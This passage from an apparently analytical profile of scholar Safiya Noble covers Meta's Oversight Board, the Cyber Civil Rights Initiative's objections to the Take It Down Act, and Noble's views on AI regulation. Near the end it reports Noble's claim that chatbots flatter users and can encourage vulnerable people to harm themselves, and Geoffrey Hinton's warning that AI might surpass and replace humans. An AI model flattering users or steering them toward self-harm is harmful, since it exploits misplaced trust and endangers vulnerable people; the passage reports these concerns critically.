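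The official board's members stayed. By the end of 2025 Meta had responded to 326 of the board's recommendations, according to Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. Turner was writing for Meta, and a response does not necessarily mean that the company complied. But the board can still overrule Meta on individual posts, including ones that Meta wants to leave up. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the Oversight Board ruled that Meta should remove a deepfake containing hate speech against refugees. A mass resignation would have made headlines, but the members would have given up that power.

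Wyskida's remarks seem to be the Real Facebook Oversight Board's last public statement. The Citizens still had the group's page online in 2026, but it listed no reports newer than 2023. The group is probably dormant, although The Citizens does not appear to have announced its closure.

The official board has taken up some of the same complaints. In September 2026, Meta said it would test Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries and might phase out fact-checking. The Oversight Board (2026) replied that Meta should not treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, partly because the people who write them often rely on fact-checkers' work. It also wanted to see how well the system had performed in the United States before Meta expanded it.

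In October the official board criticised Meta for removing political content by mistake. Meta had taken down an Instagram account belonging to No Kings, a protest movement against Trump, shortly before the US midterm elections. It had also restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election. Meta blamed technical glitches, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026).

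The critics' group mostly worried about harmful posts that Facebook left up. The Oversight Board (2026) warned that during elections Meta both removes legitimate political speech and misses material that undermines the vote. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta to publish measures of how well its election enforcement works. Meta still reports totals, such as the number of accounts it has removed, but not how often it gets these decisions wrong.

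## Noble's work with the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative and other advocacy

Noble sits on the board of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American non-profit that helps victims of non-consensual intimate imagery, which means sexual images, real or AI-generated, shared without the consent of the person shown. She still listed the seat in her biography in July 2026, without a start date. Her work on the board is not public, and she may not share all of the organisation's positions.

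Holly Jacobs founded the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative in 2012. It avoids the phrase "revenge porn" because many people who share intimate images without consent have no grudge against the person shown. Its free helpline gives adults information and emotional support, and has served more than 26,000 callers, according to the National Domestic Violence Hotline's *Staying Safe Online*. The initiative advises victims to preserve evidence as well as request the images' removal, and it keeps a list of lawyers who may take cases for low fees.

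The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative also publishes model state and federal statutes. It has filed briefs in Texas and Vermont, two of the six states whose highest courts have upheld laws against nonconsensual intimate imagery, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). A federal criminal law took longer. In 2021 the initiative welcomed a vote to add the SHIELD Act, which would have created one, to a larger bill on violence against women. The version Congress enacted in 2022 only let victims sue, which is of little help to those who cannot afford a lawyer or identify the culprit.

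### The Take It Down Act

Congress created a federal crime in 2025 through the Take It Down Act, which Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had introduced the year before. The Senate passed it unanimously and the House by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May.

The criminal part took effect immediately. It covers real images and "digital forgeries", the Act's term for sexual deepfakes. If the image shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published it online and either meant to cause harm or caused it. For a real image, they must also show that the defendant knew, or should have known, that the person expected privacy. For a deepfake, they must show that the person did not consent to publication. The offence excludes matters of public concern and anything the person had willingly exposed in public or commercially. The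 maximum sentence is two years.

The maximum sentence rises to three years if the image shows a child. In those cases, prosecutors do not have to prove a lack of consent, but they must prove that the defendant meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to sexually arouse someone. Threatening to publish an image is also a crime, which matters because blackmailers often don't carry out their threats.

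The Act's exception for people who publish sexual images of themselves looks careless. Read literally, it could protect a man who posts a video of himself with a former partner, though a court might well reject that reading.

The Act's other main part, which requires platforms to remove images, took effect on 19 May 2026. It applies to websites and apps that mainly host users' posts, and to sites that make a business of non-consensual imagery. A victim sends the platform a signed notice that identifies the image and briefly explains why the victim believes it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. If it fails, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can treat the failure as an unfair or deceptive practice.

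The Act leaves some doubt about whether platforms must remove deepfakes. Its criminal part names them separately from other intimate images, but its removal part does not mention them, and the Congressional Research Service thought a court might conclude that platforms need not remove them. It seems better to read the removal part as covering deepfakes, because the Act defines a deepfake as a type of intimate image.

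### The initiative's objections

The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative had spent years asking for a federal criminal law, but it declined to support the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which created one. Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions* quoted the technology writer Mike Masnick, who thought it showed how bad the bill was that an organisation that exists to represent victims wouldn't support it. On the day of the House vote, the initiative called the removal provision "highly susceptible to misuse" and said it would probably be counter-productive for victims, according to Gizmodo's *Activists Warn Newly Passed Bill to Combat Deepfakes Will Cause Online Chaos*.

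Suppose somebody falsely reports a lawful picture, such as a still from a commercial film that the performer agreed to make. The platform risks action by the FTC if it leaves the picture up and has misjudged the case. If it deletes the picture in good faith, the Act protects it from liability, even though the picture was lawful. With 48 hours to decide, most platforms will delete. The National Association of Attorneys General noted in *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* that the Act has no safeguards against false or malicious complaints. False reports would hurt victims too, since moderators would have to work through them to reach the real ones.

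Both the initiative and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compared the Act unfavourably with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the law behind most copyright takedowns. That law at least lets the person who posted the material contest its removal, though people still abuse it. Gizmodo cited more than 30,000 false notices between June 2019 and January 2020.

The initiative also distrusted the agency that would enforce the law. It said the FTC's chair had politicised the agency and had promised to punish platforms for ideological reasons, according to *Why a new anti-revenge porn law has free speech experts alarmed*. Trump had given critics a reason to worry in March 2025, when he told Congress, perhaps half joking, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too," because, he said, nobody was treated worse online than he was.

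This objection also applies to the federal regulation that Noble's book called for, since an agency with power over online speech might use that power quite differently under a president she opposed.

Free-speech groups shared much of the initiative's concern. In February 2025, the Center for Democracy & Technology and its allies warned senators in *Concerns Regarding the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) that the bill posed risks to lawful speech and to users' privacy and security. Critics noted that the bill's exceptions for commercial pornography and matters of public concern applied only to its criminal provisions, so a platform might have to delete a post that was legal to publish. The Electronic Frontier Foundation expected platforms to rely on crude automated filters and wanted Congress to enforce and improve existing laws instead. Public Knowledge, another digital rights group, was more receptive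 to the bill but urged Congress to also pass the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of deepfakes sue.

The critics were right about the removal rules, but their argument does not apply to the criminal provision, which closely resembles state laws that courts have upheld. The supporters had a point about speed, because a victim cannot wait weeks while an image spreads. Congress could have met both concerns by letting users appeal after a removal, which would have protected lawful posts without keeping a victim's image online any longer.

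The FTC has been cautious in enforcing the Act so far. Newsroom America reported that by 20 May 2026, the day after the removal rules took effect, the agency had written to a dozen websites urging them to comply. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which directs people to an official complaints site if a platform misses the 48-hour deadline. The FTC does not appear to have sued a platform under the Act yet, so nobody can tell whether it will enforce the rules fairly.

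Mary Anne Franks, the initiative's president and a law professor at George Washington University, has discussed the Act publicly, including in a conversation with Lawfare. Noble has made no known statement about it.

### What Noble wants from regulation

Noble had discussed a related problem two years earlier, in Bloomberg's *Whistleblowers Warn About the Dark Side of AI* (2023). She imagined a person who cannot get a job because Google's search results contain false information about them. She said asking Google to remove it would not help, because the company had hundreds of thousands of requests it would never deal with. She wanted intermediaries people could take complaints to, liability for companies with faulty products, and laws that let people seek a remedy in court.

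A legal deadline like the one in the Take It Down Act would help with the unanswered requests. But Noble's proposal is closer to the DEFIANCE Act, because it would give the injured person a hearing and perhaps compensation. It would also be slower and more expensive, and Noble acknowledged that judges did not yet know enough about technology to resolve some of these disputes.

She also thought that fines were too small to change how large technology companies behave. If chief executives were personally liable, she said, few people would want the job. That is probably an exaggeration, since the job pays so well, but executives would certainly take personal liability seriously.

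### Research centres and public events

Most of Noble's documented work outside her books has been at UCLA, where she co-founded the Center for Critical Internet Inquiry, which studies technology, power and society. In August 2020, a month before the Real Facebook Oversight Board launched, the centre received $2.9 million from the Minderoo Foundation in Australia, according to Critical Race Digital Studies' *Safiya Umoja Noble*. This was more than six times what Luminate gave The Citizens that year. Around that time, Noble also wrote an essay with Matthew Bui on the limits of "fairness" as an ethical standard for AI.

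Noble founded another centre to investigate threats to civil and human rights from unregulated technology, and a fund to support women of colour, according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023). UCLA has called the centre the Center on Race & Digital Justice, but it appears in Noble's current biography as the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice.

She also advises the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google. Gebru had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and Google wanted its employees' names removed. Gebru says Google fired her in the dispute that followed, while Google says she resigned. Noble, who did not know Gebru, messaged her that night to ask if she was all right and, by Noble's account, offered to help her find a fellowship. The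 institute studies harm from existing AI systems, including harm to the workers who prepare their data. At one of its events, Noble and Gebru shared a panel with a man who had labelled disturbing output from OpenAI's models and who described the trauma this caused him.

Noble reached a much larger audience in October 2020, when *Time* reported on her conversation with Prince Harry and Meghan, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, about the harms of technology. Meghan had already cited Noble's book on how the digital world shapes people's ideas about race. In 2022 the NAACP and the couple's foundation, Archewell, gave Noble their first Digital Civil Rights Award, which honours people who work on social justice and technology.

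In February 2021 Noble also spoke on a panel called *Digital Rights Are Human Rights*, with Jessica Dheere of Ranking Digital Rights and Rasha Abdul-Rahim of Amnesty Tech. The organisers, who ran a campaign linked to the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, thought platforms had been right to remove Trump after the attack on the Capitol, but called this a "band-aid". They wanted to discuss how the platforms' use of data amplified bias and incited violence. This subject was more ambitious than the Real Facebook Oversight Board's campaign that month to keep Trump off Facebook, and closer to the argument of Noble's book, though it was the organisers who wrote the panel's announcement.

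### Present harms and warnings of extinction

In 2023, Noble told Bloomberg that her biggest worry about AI was predictions that limit people's opportunities. She said some universities use software to predict which applicants will graduate within four years. Noble had worked 30 hours a week as an undergraduate because her parents could not pay, and she said she would have failed such a test. The harm depends on how a university uses the prediction. Noble was concerned that it would admit somebody else, though it could also use a low score to decide who needs a grant.

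In *The Questions For AI*, a late 2025 interview, Wakelee-Lynch suggested to Noble that companies might object that they only record what people do and make no judgement about who they are. Noble answered with the example of the 2008 mortgage crisis. Lenders used statistical models to find customers for risky loans. They did not need to look for Black borrowers, because decades of housing discrimination had already shaped where Black families lived and what they owned, and the models led lenders to them anyway. This is a good answer, and it extends her book's point about unintended discrimination from search to lending.

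By then Noble was also worried about chatbots. She argued that a search engine gives users a ranked list of pages, whereas a chatbot gives them one answer in a human-sounding voice, and that people who get correct answers to easy questions learn to trust it with serious ones. She called chatbots some of the most dangerous products on the market because they flatter users and, at their worst, encourage children and vulnerable people to harm themselves. She also said they were only a little more than 50 per cent reliable. Reliability varies with the model and the question, but her argument about misplaced trust does not depend on that figure.

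Noble has said much less about extinction. In a statement on her MacArthur Fellowship page, the MacArthur Foundation's *Safiya Noble* (2021), she asks how to undo "autonomous AI systems that threaten life on the planet". She does not explain there which systems she means or what kind of threat they pose, and the surrounding questions concern racial profiling, the sale of personal data and inequality.

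Noble criticized the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in developing the most powerful AI, telling Bloomberg that the people behind it wanted their rivals to slow down "so they can catch up". That may be true of Elon Musk, who soon announced his own chatbot. But it poorly explains why academics with no company to protect signed the letter, and a warning can be correct even if the person giving it stands to profit. Noble went further than the letter in one respect, saying that many types of AI should be abolished. She was not convinced that AI could be used for good.

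Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent modern neural networks and left Google in 2023, told Rolling Stone India that the possibility of AI becoming much smarter than people and replacing them was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". He said that bias and discrimination also needed urgent action. He was answering a question about Gebru's ideas, but his reply applies to Noble's as well.

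Hinton is right that extinction would be worse than anything on Noble's list, and it is no less likely because her examples are already happening. But governments can act before deciding which harms are worse. Noble complained to Bloomberg that companies release products without anyone first checking whether they will do damage, and Hinton's fears are an even stronger reason to check.
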